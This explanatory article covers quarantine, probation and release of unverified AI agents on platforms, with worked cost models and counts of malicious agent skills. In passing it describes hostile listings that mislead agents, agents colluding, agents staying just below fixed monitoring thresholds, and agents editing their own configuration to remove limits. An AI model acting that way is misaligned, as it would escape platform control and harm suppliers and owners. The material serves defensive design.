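# Quarantine for unverified AI agents: restricted access, monitored probation and release

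## What a quarantine for AI agents is and where the idea comes from

A quarantine for AI agents is a restricted environment for agents that an organisation has neither refused nor admitted. An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model and tools to take actions, such as placing an order or editing a record. Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing agent applies to place orders on a supplier marketplace. The marketplace knows the manufacturer and can hold it to a contract, but the agent lacks the robustness certificate that the marketplace asks every agent for. This certificate is evidence from a tester that an agent keeps to its task when it meets hostile inputs, such as an instruction hidden in a product listing.

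The marketplace has three options. It can refuse the agent and lose the manufacturer's orders, along with a good part of its future trade if most newcomers are in the same position. It can admit the agent and learn about its weaknesses from what happens to the suppliers. Or it can quarantine the agent, which means letting it in under tight limits, watching it, and then releasing it, keeping it in quarantine or expelling it.

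The platform is the organisation, market or site that runs the quarantine and whose systems the agent is trying to use, here the marketplace. The owner is the person or company legally answerable for the agent, here the manufacturer. Entry requirements are what an agent must show before the platform gives it ordinary access. Probation is the period in quarantine during which the platform records and judges the agent's conduct. An exposure cap is a limit on the total loss the agent could cause before the platform stops it. Full access means the ordinary permissions of an admitted agent, which still have limits. For example, an admitted purchasing agent should not be able to read other buyers' orders. Promotion and demotion mean raising or lowering an agent's permissions based on its record.

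The platform can make two kinds of error. A false release gives a harmful agent full access, and a false hold keeps a harmless one in quarantine. Neither count means much alone, because a platform that never released any agent would have no false releases but would falsely hold every harmless agent.

### Sandboxes, pre-release tests and isolation

A sandbox is a technical enclosure that limits what a program can reach, and a platform may put all its agents in one, including those it trusts. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) recommends this for markets in which agents trade, with each agent running in its own local sandbox and reaching the wider market only after local safety checks. A quarantine usually relies on such enclosures, but it is also a status that an agent enters for a reason and leaves when someone decides to release it. An auditor can tell the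 two apart by asking who decides on release, on what record and by what date. If nobody at the platform can answer, the platform is either running a sandbox or refusing agents access without saying so.

A model's developer runs pre-release tests before anyone depends on the model, to decide whether to release it. The platform, by contrast, receives a finished agent that its owner already uses. The model behind the purchasing agent may have passed every test its developer set, but the marketplace would still know rather little about the agent, because the owner has wrapped the model in instructions, tools and control code. Tomašev and colleagues point out that this wrapping, which engineers call scaffolding, can bring out different skills. The stakes also differ, because at least some of the orders placed during a quarantine are likely to be real, and a supplier will ship them.

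Quarantine is most easily confused with the isolation of an agent that has already misbehaved, partly because vendors use the same word for both. *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2025), a log of edits to Microsoft's manuals, describes this kind of isolation in Entra, the company's identity and access service. When an administrator confirms that an attacker has compromised an agent, Entra sets the agent's risk level to high, which triggers any policy the organisation has configured to block agents at that level. Entra's warning signs include a spike in sign-ins above the agent's usual rate and attempts to reach resources the agent does not usually touch. Both signs depend on a record of the agent's usual behaviour, and the purchasing agent has no such record on this marketplace. The platform quarantines it because evidence is missing, without accusing it of anything, and has to design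 the monitoring accordingly.

### Network access control

The holding area came into computing in the 2000s with network access control. A company laptop that had missed its security updates could carry a worm onto the office network, so network equipment began to check each computer's condition as it connected. In Cisco's version, Network Admission Control, a small program on the computer collected facts such as the versions of its antivirus software and virus definitions. The program sent these through a router to a policy server, which admitted the computer, refused it, restricted its access or placed it in a quarantined area.

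Microsoft's version, Network Access Protection, arrived with Windows Vista and Windows Server 2008, and its treatment of computers that failed its checks is the closest ancestor of an agent quarantine. Each computer sent a statement of its health to a server, which compared it with the administrator's policy. The policy might require current updates, current virus signatures and an active firewall. A computer that failed the check was placed on a restricted network, where "remediation servers" held the missing items. It installed them, went through the check again and, if it passed, moved to the ordinary network. In network access control generally, administrators often created the restricted network by assigning the computer's port to a virtual network that could reach only the update servers.

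Two design ideas from that period also apply to AI agents. Designers expected some legitimate users to fail the check, so they built the way out of quarantine together with the way in. They also distinguished inspecting a device before admission from responding to what its user does after admission. An agent quarantine needs both, but relies more on the second.

Cisco's product reached end of life on 30 November 2011. Microsoft deprecated Network Access Protection in Windows Server 2012 R2, removed it from Windows Server 2016 and left the client program out of Windows 10. Other vendors also sold network access control, so the technique did not depend on these two products.

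### Permeability and the agent market

The versions for AI agents are recent. In September 2025, *Virtual Agent Economies*, a Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, described a "sandbox economy", a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents transact with one another. The paper classifies these economies by origin (deliberate or accidental) and by permeability, meaning how far events inside and outside the sandbox can affect each other. An accidental and fully permeable sandbox amounts to agents taking part in the ordinary economy, while a fully sealed one would be useless because its agents could do nothing for anyone outside it.

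A platform can set permeability separately in each direction. The marketplace could let the purchasing agent read live supplier listings while sending the agent's orders to a simulator. Real listings, including hostile ones, could then influence the agent, but the agent couldn't affect suppliers. Or the marketplace could start with invented listings as well as simulated orders, which would protect everybody but yield weaker evidence. Tomašev and colleagues expect the choice to vary by sector. Riskier sectors might require a first test in an impermeable sandbox, while low-risk ones might not. The researchers also suggest that agents might trade in their own currency, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money, as partial insulation. A single marketplace could do something similar with purchasing credit that it issues and can cancel.

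They mainly fear contagion that spreads beyond any one marketplace. As a warning, they cite the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading programs are thought to have set off a sudden collapse in share prices. They also stress that the permeability of a whole economy is a collective property that no single actor controls. A platform running a quarantine has more control, because it decides which of its own functions the agent may call. But it can't control what a purchasing agent does on its owner's computers or on other sites where it may be trading at the same time.

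The second DeepMind paper, *Distributional AGI Safety*, followed in December 2025 from an overlapping group of authors. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a system able to do any task that humans routinely do, and the paper takes up the possibility that it emerges first from many limited agents working together. The safety of each agent would then not settle the safety of the group, so the authors propose rules for the market in which the agents meet. There are four layers:

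- market design, which includes identities tied to legal owners, tamper-proof records, deposits that an agent forfeits for malicious or negligent conduct, and automatic brakes on trading;
- baseline safety standards for each agent;
- monitoring, by software and by independent human overseers;
- outside regulation, including liability and insurance.

The authors acknowledge that the layers cover one another's gaps only if they fail for largely different reasons. The same is true of a quarantine. If, for illustration, an entrance test and a probation each miss one harmful agent in ten, together they miss one in a hundred when their misses are unrelated, and one in ten when both miss the same agents. A probation that repeats the certificate's tests therefore adds little.

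Two parts of the proposal bear directly on the purchasing agent. First, to enter the market, the agent would have to meet baseline standards and have proof of who owns it. The standards cover certified resistance to hostile inputs, a reliable way for overseers to stop the agent, containment, alignment with its intended goals, auditable decisions and defences against malicious prompts. Second, as a control on runaway growth in capability, the market could automatically quarantine agents and impose strict quotas on their resources if monitoring finds that they have crossed a threshold. The suggested thresholds concern hoarding computing power, spawning new agents quickly, or a sudden jump in success on benchmark tasks.

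Tomašev and colleagues propose both an entrance standard and a quarantine, but the quarantine is for agents already inside. They describe no intermediate place for an applicant that fails the standard, and under their rules the purchasing agent would stay out until it had a certificate. A quarantine for unverified agents combines the entrance standard with the quarantine. It also inherits what the paper calls the leakage problem, which is that each channel that makes an agent useful can also carry out something nobody intended. For a quarantine, leakage is any passage of capability, data or influence across its boundary that the platform did not intend. The paper is a design argument without experiments, and Tomašev and colleagues say that many of the measures are not yet fully developed.

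### Microsoft's quarantined collection

Microsoft (2025) came closest to releasing a quarantine for AI agents under that name when it announced Agent 365 in November 2025. The product manages an organisation's agents and includes a registry of them. Administrators could quarantine unsanctioned agents so that users could not find them and the agents could not connect to other agents or to the organisation's resources.

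Microsoft's documentation described a more limited quarantine. Entra's registry sorted agents into collections, and agents in the predefined quarantined collection could not discover users or other agents. The documentation compares access control to deciding who can enter a room, and collections to deciding who in the room can be seen and spoken to. By that division, placing an agent in the quarantined collection would not by itself have stopped it from using a database whose address it already had. Blocking that use required a separate access policy. Similarly, if a marketplace hid its supplier directory from a purchasing agent but left the ordering function open, the agent could still order from suppliers on a list provided by its owner.

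The general permission for editing collections did not cover the quarantined one, which had a separate permission, *AgentCollection.ReadWrite.Quarantined*. According to its entry, this permission required an administrator's consent and existed only for software acting on behalf of a signed-in user. This stricter control is worth copying because anyone who can edit the list of quarantined agents can release them. The entry lists no published programming methods for using the permission, which suggests that the feature was unfinished.

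By April 2026 the main text of the documentation listed only the organisation-wide collection and custom ones, and the quarantined collection appeared only in a list of frequent questions. On 9 April Microsoft's *Simplifying agent management with Agent 365* (2026) announced that the registry and collections pages in Entra's administration site would close on 1 May. Agent 365 became the single registry, while Entra kept the agents' identities and the rules on what those identities may access. Microsoft assured customers that the old registry's capabilities continued to exist, but it named only identity, registration and governance controls and did not mention collections. Microsoft's *Agent Registry API transition to Agent 365* (2026) warned that agents registered only through the old programming interface, including harmless ones, would stop functioning unless somebody re-registered them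 before 15 June.

The successor has no obvious equivalent. Microsoft's June 2026 documentation lists these actions for an agent: install, uninstall, block, unblock, delete, assign a new owner, publish and reject its submission. Blocking an agent prevents everyone in the organisation from using it. For agents that employees run on their own Windows machines, Microsoft (2026) offered tools to find them and to block common ways of running them, starting with an agent called OpenClaw. These controls cover the first two answers from the marketplace example, refuse and admit, but not the third.

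Later additions control agents already in use. Dynamic Permissions, which Microsoft announced in October 2026, give an agent only the authority that an approved task needs and let it expire when the task ends, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents' permissions when they stray* (2026). Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft unveils tools to monitor and corral rogue AI agents*, reported that administrators would be able to block a risky agent from making changes, require a person to step in, or shut the agent down. By November, Microsoft (2026) counted more than 50 million agents registered in Agent 365 since May, and its continuously updated risk rating for each agent had reached preview. A platform could build a quarantine from these tools, but a rating that changes with an agent's behaviour does not settle what a new agent with no record may do at first.

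### Where the comparison with computers fails

Network access control worked because a computer's health was a short list of facts that software could read. An update could correct a fault, and a second reading could confirm the correction. The manufacturer can likewise obtain the purchasing agent's missing certificate, but the certificate only shows how the agent did on inputs that a tester chose. The marketplace wants to know the agent's disposition, meaning how it will act on inputs that nobody has tried yet, and no file on any machine records that. Researchers have made progress in reading the internal workings of AI models, but Tomašev and colleagues judge that such methods cannot yet replace thorough tests of behaviour.

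A remediation server also can't repair an agent by installing good judgement. The owner can rewrite the agent's instructions or change its model, which may help, but the marketplace then has to check the agent again because it is partly new.

An agent can also do harm without being broken into. The Indian Express' *Microsoft expands Project Perception to monitor, contain rogue AI agents inside enterprises* quotes Hayete Gallot, head of Microsoft Security, who says that agents may not behave as intended and will collude with other agents "without needing to be compromised". Gallot was introducing a product to counter this behavior, which is a reason to discount the confident "will", but the comparison with laptops only requires that agents might behave this way. A patched laptop can catch a new infection too, but an agent can go wrong just by reading a document in the course of its work, which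 a check at admission cannot cover. Help Net Security gives the example of an agent with appropriate access that encounters a malicious instruction in an outside file.

A laptop's list of installed updates stays the same whether or not anyone checks it, but *Distributional AGI Safety* expects advanced agents to adjust their behavior to stay just below any fixed threshold. It recommends that overseers vary their triggers and keep them hidden.

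These differences change the purpose of the restricted area. A quarantined laptop only fetched its updates, which took seconds on a wired connection and perhaps minutes on a slow wireless one. The purchasing agent has to work during its quarantine, because the platform judges it by its conduct, and it must stay until it has placed enough orders to be judged. Some of its actions must therefore take effect outside the quarantine, which is why the platform needs an exposure cap. The need to work and stay longer also makes a mistaken hold far more harmful than it was for a laptop.

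Part of the old procedure still applies. A marketplace can check at once whether the purchasing agent has a verified owner, a working stop command and a connected activity log, and the owner can supply whichever is missing, much as the laptop fetched its update. These checks don't require weeks of probation. The marketplace does need a period of observed work to answer the question behind the certificate, which is how the agent behaves when an input is designed to mislead it.

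## Deciding whether to refuse, quarantine or admit an agent

Entry requirements for AI agents exist mostly as proposals. Together, two of these proposals would require a verified owner, a record of the model and its version, a declared purpose, passing scores on robustness tests, and a reliable way to stop the agent.

### Entry requirements

Tomašev and colleagues would prove who owns an agent by giving it a cryptographic key and linking that key, in a central directory, to the owner's verified legal identity. They would require the same for any agent that the first agent helps to create. The manufacturer's purchasing agent meets this requirement, which matters most to the marketplace because it settles who pays for a loss.

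A record of the model and version shows whether the agent that passed a test is the one now placing orders. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) proposes storing a hash of the agent's architecture and weights, a short fingerprint that changes if either changes. If the manufacturer rents the model from a developer, it never sees the weights, so it can't compute the hash and has to rely on the developer's version number. The hash leaves out the agent's instructions and tools, so the marketplace should ask the manufacturer to register those too.

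Even a complete record can miss a change in an agent's behavior. *Technical Report* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026), a study from the security company Snyk, examined agent skills, packages of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do. On ClawHub, a public registry for the OpenClaw agent, 2.9% of skills relied on material that they fetched from outside addresses while running. Whoever controls such an address can change how an agent behaves without changing any registered file.

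Tomašev and colleagues propose that each agent declare its purpose by registering a role, such as data analyst, which the market would use to limit the functions the agent may call and the data it may read. An agent registered as a buyer could place orders but couldn't edit a supplier's listings. Robustness certificates would follow common standards, and agents would have to renew them as tests improve. The stop command would also have to reach tasks that the agent has handed to other agents, since otherwise a second agent could go on ordering for the purchasing agent after it was stopped.

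Open registries require far less. ERC-8004, launched in January 2026, is a protocol that lets anyone register an agent on a blockchain so that strangers can look it up. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted more than 170,000 registered agents on three blockchains by mid-May. On those blockchains, only 3%, 4% and 15% of agents had both a valid registration file and a live address for reaching the agent. The protocol also provides for a registry of independent checks on agents' work, its closest equivalent to a robustness certificate, but the paper found no working deployment of it.

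The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to tools. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) found that its registries let anyone publish a tool server without effective security checks. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, warns that attackers can exploit this lack of checks to impersonate legitimate services, and recommends tying each server's identity to a cryptographic key or certificate. A platform that refused every applicant with incomplete evidence would turn away nearly everything from such registries.

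### Four ways to fall short

When evidence is missing, the platform should consider whether observing the agent's work could supply it. Observation can do this for the purchasing agent's certificate, but it can't establish who is responsible for an agent, however many orders the agent places correctly. Quarantine also depends on being able to stop the agent. The marketplace should therefore refuse an agent that lacks a verified owner or a stop command until it has both.

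A narrow failure on a test may be mostly chance. Suppose the certificate requires an agent to resist 90 of 100 hostile inputs, and the purchasing agent resists 88. Luck typically moves such a score by about three points, so the result is only weak evidence that this agent is worse than one that narrowly passed. A test of 1,000 inputs would reduce this variation to about one percentage point and might cost less than weeks of probation. The agent can work in quarantine until the retest. The platform should allow only one such retest, because if an owner can keep repeating a short test, the agent will eventually pass by luck.

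A platform should refuse an agent when there is evidence of harm, but a warning sign is often much weaker evidence than it seems. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) searched 98,380 skills for suspicious patterns and found them in 4,287. The researchers ran each flagged skill in an isolated container, with fake passwords planted as bait, and 762 behaved suspiciously. A manual review of those confirmed 157 as malicious, or about one in 27 of the skills first flagged. A pattern match is therefore a reason to look more closely, perhaps in quarantine. If an agent sends planted passwords to an outside address, the platform should refuse it.

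Quarantine best suits an agent whose model has changed since certification. Its owner is known and it may have a good record, but that evidence comes from the old model. Baxi would cancel the certificate after any change to the weights or architecture and require a new audit. Applied strictly, that rule would stop the manufacturer's orders whenever a developer updated the underlying model. Quarantine lets the orders continue at lower risk while a tester repeats the audit.

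### A gate set by the weakest score

Baxi, an independent researcher, describes the most explicit entry gate. It starts with a registration record that has five entries: a unique cryptographic identifier, the hash of the architecture and weights, information about the model's training, the agent's first robustness scores, and the time of registration. The record has no entry for a legal owner, a declared purpose or a stop command, so the marketplace would have to add all three.

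Three scores between 0 and 1 determine what the agent may do:

- Constraint compliance measures whether a model still obeys its instructions when the tester compresses the information it works from. The gate uses the worst result over five levels of compression.
- Epistemic robustness comes from five rounds of questions that end with an invented claim, to see whether the model accepts it.
- Behavioural alignment comes from five rounds of dialogue about an ethical dilemma, in which the tester raises conflicting considerations and invents pressure from institutions.

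Each score has its own list of thresholds. The gate finds the highest tier that each score reaches and gives the agent the lowest of the three:

tier = min(g₁(compliance), g₂(robustness), g₃(alignment)),

where each g turns a score into a tier number. Higher tiers permit riskier actions, from small pre-approved tasks up to self-modification, under a budget ceiling that bounds the possible loss. Certified scores also count for less as they age.

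Suppose each score must reach 0.5 for tier 1, 0.7 for tier 2 and 0.9 for tier 3. An agent that scores 0.92, 0.75 and 0.45 reaches tiers 3, 2 and 0, so the gate places it in the lowest of these, tier 0, which permits no economic action. The average of the same scores is 0.71, which would be enough for tier 2. The scheme has no tier for an agent with unknown scores. Every agent must take the tests when it registers, so the purchasing agent would have to take them or stay out.

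Baxi gives two reasons for using the minimum. An agent that resists every false claim but ignores its constraints still can't do precise work safely, and in his earlier studies a high score on one test did not predict a high score on another. The first reason is stronger, because taking the minimum makes sense when each weakness can cause the loss by itself, as when a purchasing agent ignores its spending limit. The lack of correlation is a reason to measure all three qualities, but it doesn't determine how a platform should combine them.

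The evidence for the scores is thin. Baxi designed all three tests and took the supporting results from his own papers, which covered seven to nine models. He reports a correlation of 0.08 between epistemic robustness and model size, but with nine models, that result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. The studies also tested models rather than finished agents.

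The alignment test gives a model zero unless it changes its position or its confidence drops by at least two points, and under the minimum rule that zero alone keeps an agent out. But a marketplace may well want a purchasing agent that stays on task when someone invents authority to divert it. The two models with the best reasoning in Baxi's study, o3 and GPT-5, had the lowest alignment scores, both under 0.5. An auditor should also check the formula for epistemic robustness, which as printed raises the score of a model that accepts more fabrications, though the text beneath it mentions the correction.

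Taking the minimum across tests also accumulates their errors. If three tests each wrongly fail a sound agent one time in ten, and their errors are unrelated, the gate wrongly fails 27% of sound agents. Baxi requires at least three evaluator models of different designs to score each test, and replaces any that agree too closely with the rest. This guards against a biased evaluator, but not against a test that measures the wrong thing. He acknowledges that nobody has yet tried the gate in a simulation or a pilot.

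The marketplace could reasonably apply the weakest-link rule to its pass-or-fail requirements, such as a verified owner and a working stop command. It should not refuse an agent because of these three scores until independent testers have shown that low scores predict losses. Until then, a low score is a reason to quarantine the agent.

### What each answer costs

Let p be the probability that an applicant is harmful. The following illustrative amounts combine the gains and losses of the marketplace, its suppliers and the owner. A harmless agent with full access is worth 10,000. A harmful agent costs 500,000 if the marketplace admits it and 5,000 if it stays in quarantine until expelled. Delaying a harmless agent in quarantine costs 2,000, and running the quarantine costs 500 per agent. Refusal is worth zero.

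Admission is then worth 10,000 × (1 − p) − 500,000 × p on average, or 10,000 − 510,000p. Without quarantine, the marketplace would admit agents with p below about 2% (10,000 ÷ 510,000) and refuse the rest.

Suppose first that probation releases every harmless agent and no harmful one. Quarantine is then worth 8,000 × (1 − p) − 5,000 × p − 500, or 7,500 − 13,000p. This equals the value of admission when 2,500 = 497,000p, at a p of about 0.5%, and falls to zero when 7,500 = 13,000p, at a p of about 58%. The marketplace should admit the agent if p is below the lower limit, refuse it if p is above the upper limit and quarantine it in between.

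Now suppose that probation passes one harmful agent in ten. Each harmful agent still costs 5,000 in quarantine, plus an average of 50,000 afterwards, so quarantine is worth 7,500 − 63,000p. Quarantine and admission are worth the same when 2,500 = 447,000p, which puts p at about 0.6%. The value of quarantine falls to zero when 7,500 = 63,000p, which puts p at about 12%.

| Chance that the agent is harmful | Admit | Quarantine, perfect sorting | Quarantine, passes 10% of harmful agents |
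|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 8,470 | 7,461 | 7,311 |
| 1% | 4,900 | 7,370 | 6,870 |
| 5% | −15,500 | 6,850 | 4,350 |
| 20% | −92,000 | 4,900 | −5,100 |
| 60% | −296,000 | −300 | −30,300 |

The lower limit barely changes, because applicants near it are so rarely harmful that sorting errors matter little. The upper limit falls by about four-fifths. A quarantine that sorts badly should therefore take far fewer agents and turn away the riskiest applicants, which a platform may be most tempted to quarantine "just to be safe". If probation passed about 74% of harmful agents, the two limits would meet at about 2% and quarantine would never be the best option.

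The limits also depend on what an admitted agent can do. If the rules for full access capped the loss from a harmful agent at 50,000, the marketplace with perfect sorting could admit agents with p up to 5.3%. Tightening those rules could let many harmless agents avoid quarantine.

The delay in quarantine gives owners a reason to obtain a certificate. Tomašev and colleagues warn of adverse selection, where agents that skip safety checks may win the business if those checks make other agents slower and more expensive. They suggest that certified agents should be able to charge more. Quarantine would add to the problem if owners could skip the tests without losing anything.

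### Where the chance of harm could come from

A platform could start from the share of harmful agents among similar applicants. The nearest public data are counts of malicious skills. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research group, cites one of the highest figures, Bitdefender's estimate that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills analysed in the first weeks were malicious. The share reported in Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026) started at 12% and fell below 8% within weeks, as ClawHub grew. Two academic studies found far lower shares. *MalSkills* (2026) presents a scanner and its results on seven registries, and *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) applies another scanner to all of ClawHub. In both studies, people reviewed what the scanner flagged.

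| Count | Date (2026) | Skills examined | Found malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, two registries | January | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| Koi, ClawHub | before 16 February | 2,857 | 341 | 12% |
| Koi, ClawHub | 16 February | over 10,700 | 824 | under 8% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, mainly ClawHub | February | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% |
| *MalSkills*, seven registries | by March | 150,108 | 400 | 0.27% |
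| *MalSkills*, ClawHub only | by March | 37,858 | 230 | 0.6% |
| *From Instructions to Exploits*, ClawHub | April | 66,157 | 627 | 0.95% |

The estimates differ partly because people counted differently. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues had no time to review every skill their detectors flagged, so their figure is a minimum. *SKILLLITE* (2026) repeats a Cisco statement that one campaign had planted over 800 malicious skills, roughly 20% of ClawHub. But 800 is 20% of 4,000, and the registry held over 10,700 skills when Koi had found 824 malicious ones. The Cisco percentage may combine a later count of malicious skills with an earlier registry size. Koi also sells protection against such skills, which is a reason to give the academic counts more weight.

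Most of the malicious skills came from very few people. One campaign accounted for 335 of the first 341 that Koi found, and one actor for 54% of those that Liu and colleagues confirmed. *MalSkillBench* (2026) attributes most of its 703 malicious skills to a few large campaigns. In *From Instructions to Exploits*, two publishers supplied 88% of the malicious skills, and without them the malicious share of skills on ClawHub falls from 0.95% to about 0.1%. The lower limit in the worked example lies between those two figures, so knowing who published a skill can change the decision from quarantine to admission.

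Counts of malicious agents are harder to find than counts of malicious skills. Liu and colleagues cite a survey of 755,297 custom chatbots in OpenAI's GPT Store that found policy violations in 2,051 of them (0.27%). However, a policy violation can be much milder than theft.

A test result can then raise or lower the starting figure. Suppose 100 of 10,000 skills are malicious, close to ClawHub's share in April. On a balanced set of 200 skills, the scanner in *MalSkills* caught 92% of the malicious ones and wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless ones. At those rates, it would flag 92 malicious skills and 495 harmless ones, so p would be about 16% for a flagged skill and less than 0.1% for an unflagged one. The flagged skill should be quarantined if quarantine sorts perfectly, but refused if quarantine lets 10% of harmful agents through.

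In use, the accuracy of the scanner's flags varied between registries. Reviewers confirmed 230 of its 252 flags (91%) on ClawHub, but only 25 of 97 (26%) on Skills Directory. A platform therefore can't assume a scanner will be as accurate as it was in a published test, and needs to review a sample of its own flags.

Clean results need the same caution. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that ClawHub's three scanners disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all three had checked. Two reviewers also labelled 180 skills by hand, and each scanner caught between 22% and 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought deserved a closer look. If the skills in the example went through the weakest scanner, again with 5% false alarms, a clean result would leave p at about 0.8%, which is too high for admission. With the strongest, p would be about 0.4%, which is low enough. Both values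 are rough, because the reviewers' standard was broader than malice and their sample came from a pool of only 276 skills.

Ratings from an open registry are worse evidence than either. On the three ERC-8004 blockchains, Xiong and colleagues flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers as part of coordinated groups of fake accounts. The median cost of submitting a rating was between about 0.3 and 5.5 US cents, so an owner could buy the purchasing agent an excellent reputation for a few dollars.

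The purchasing agent differs from most of these skills because its owner is known and has signed a contract, which makes deliberate malice less likely. But its missing certificate was meant to cover how it responds to hostile inputs, which counts of malicious skills don't measure. Such inputs are common in some places. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) classified 18% of 228,684 posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as toxic, manipulative or malicious. That figure doesn't show how often agents fall for such posts.

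The marketplace can decide without an exact figure for p. On the illustrative costs, if its probation passes one harmful agent in ten, quarantine is the best choice for any p between about 0.6% and 12%. The marketplace cannot show that the purchasing agent's risk is below 0.6%, because it has no evidence on misleading inputs. The known owner and the contract are good reasons to think that the risk is well below 12%. The marketplace should therefore quarantine the agent.

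## Setting what a quarantined agent may do

Under the illustrative costs, a harmful agent does 5,000 of damage in quarantine and 500,000 with full access. Quarantine reduces the damage this much only if it limits what the agent can do. But tight limits also leave the marketplace with less of the purchasing agent's work to judge it by. So for each permission, the marketplace needs to know how much the agent could cost someone and what its conduct would reveal.

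### Four ways to let an agent work

The strictest useful setting is read-only access. The purchasing agent can search listings and compare prices, and the marketplace can see which pages it opens. The agent can't spend anything, but it could pass on what it reads, so it shouldn't be able to see other buyers' orders or suppliers' private prices. This setting yields little evidence on whether a hostile listing can mislead the agent, which is the question the missing certificate leaves open. The effect would mostly show in the agent's later actions, and read-only access allows very few.

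In the second setting, the agent drafts orders and a person decides whether to send them. The reviewer could be the manufacturer's own buyer, who knows whether the factory needs 400 bearings, or someone on the marketplace's staff, who is better placed to spot a supplier with a bad history. Reviewing 20 drafts a day at three minutes each takes an hour. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) concludes that user approval is not a reliable security boundary, because an agent can read malicious instructions that its human reviewer never sees. Reviewers also tend to read less closely as they approve more drafts.

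The third setting lets the agent act freely on copies or test data, for example by placing orders that go to a simulator. The marketplace can plant as many hostile listings as it likes, because a misled agent harms nobody. However, simulated suppliers don't deliver late or dispute an invoice unless someone programs them to, and the agent may be able to tell that the orders aren't real.

Finally, the agent can place real orders under caps. This setting gives the most realistic evidence, but it is the only one of the four in which the agent itself can send a supplier a wrong order.

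An agent can be under several of these settings at once. The marketplace could let the purchasing agent place small orders for real, require approval for large ones and send any order based on a planted listing to the simulator.

### Which actions the platform can undo

The choice of setting for each action should depend mainly on whether anyone can reverse it. For the purchasing agent, the ranking might look like this:

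| Action | Can the marketplace undo it? | Setting in quarantine |
|---|---|---|
| Save a draft order | Yes | Allow |
| Order a stock item | Yes, until the supplier ships it | Allow under caps |
| Order a custom-made part | Rarely, once production starts | Draft for approval |
| Send a supplier a message | No, once someone has read it | Allow fixed forms only |
| Start a sub-agent that can order | It can stop the sub-agent but not recall shipped goods | Refuse |

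A platform can make some actions easier to reverse by delaying them. If a marketplace holds each of the agent's orders for 24 hours before passing it on, it can cancel a faulty one at almost no cost. The hold helps only if someone notices the fault within those 24 hours, and it makes the agent useless for urgent orders.

Spending is the easiest action to limit because it is measured in numbers. The marketplace can cap the value of each order and the daily total, restrict the agent to stock items, and deliver only to the manufacturer's registered address. The address rule makes theft much less attractive without reducing the number of orders the marketplace can observe.

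Messages are harder to restrict, since a spending cap doesn't limit the harm they can do. The agent might persuade a supplier's employee to ship goods outside the marketplace or reveal a password. Fixed forms for asking about stock, price and delivery dates cover much of what a buyer needs. If the agent needs to write free text, a person can approve the message first.

Some suppliers may answer through their own sales agents, and free text between two agents can carry hostile instructions in either direction. Offers with separate fields for price, quantity and delivery date let the agents negotiate with little room for other content. The marketplace should block all contact between quarantined agents. If two unproven agents went wrong together, it would be hard to tell which one started it, and neither agent's record would be very useful.

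A sub-agent is an agent that another agent launches to do part of its task. Baxi would allow a certified agent to delegate a task only if the sub-agent is itself certified for that task. The delegating agent would be liable for the sub-agent's violations, and the delegation would go on its record. In practice the owner has to bear that liability, since the owner is the party the marketplace can hold to a contract. The marketplace can't stop the manufacturer from running sub-agents on its own computers, perhaps to compare listings. But it can require every order to carry the purchasing agent's key, so that all orders count against the same cap.

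A platform should treat different kinds of self-modification differently. An agent that keeps notes on which suppliers deliver late is changing itself slightly, and forbidding this would prevent ordinary work. New tools, rewritten instructions or a different model are larger changes, which the manufacturer should register before they take effect. An agent that can edit its own configuration may be able to remove its own limits. Eykholt and colleagues describe this risk in OpenClaw, which typically runs with its user's full privileges and can reach its own code. The marketplace should therefore keep the purchasing agent's caps on its own computers, where the agent has no access to them.

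### Baxi's action hierarchy and exposure theorem

Baxi arranges an agent's actions in five steps of rising risk, each with a larger budget than the one before:

1. carrying out small, pre-approved tasks;
2. accepting contracts with verified objectives;
3. making contracts with other parties on its own;
4. starting sub-agents and delegating to them;
5. modifying itself and expanding its capabilities.

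Reordering a standard part from an approved supplier would be step 1, while choosing a supplier and agreeing a price would be step 3. An agent certified for one step may also do what the lower steps allow. This system is simple to administer, but it ties the kinds of action an agent may take to the amount it may spend. For example, an agent allowed to start sub-agents also gets a larger budget than one that only buys, even if it needs the sub-agents just for reading. Messages to people have no step of their own. The fifth step also conflicts with Baxi's rule on changed models, because an agent that rewrote its own weights would lose the certificate that allowed it to do so.

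The budgets lead to a theorem. Baxi defines an agent's exposure as the sum of the penalties on all the contracts it currently holds, and states that at any time

exposure ≤ Bₖ,

where k is the agent's current tier and Bₖ is the budget ceiling for that tier. With a ceiling of $4,000 and a penalty of $200 on each contract, an agent could hold at most 20 contracts at once. The proof takes as given that each tier enforces a ceiling on total penalties, and the bound follows immediately. What the theorem adds is that the ceiling depends on the agent's weakest score and falls as its certificate ages. An agent therefore can't raise its ceiling without showing better robustness in an audit.

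The bound counts only the penalties written into contracts, so an order for the wrong part might add $200 to the agent's exposure but cost the manufacturer far more by stopping a production line. The bound can also fail when an agent drops to a lower tier, because its existing contracts may exceed the new ceiling. The marketplace would then have to cancel some of them, which is difficult once the goods have shipped. Baxi shows that agents passing a task along a chain can't reach a higher tier than the weakest of them, but each agent still has its own ceiling, so the combined exposure of five agents working side by side can reach the sum of their five ceilings.

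Baxi leaves the means of enforcement to later work but suggests some, including deposits of computing credit that an agent can forfeit and payments held back until someone verifies the work. An auditor can still use the theorem as a specification. In the example above, the auditor would submit a 21st contract and check whether the platform refuses it.

### Checking each action before it runs

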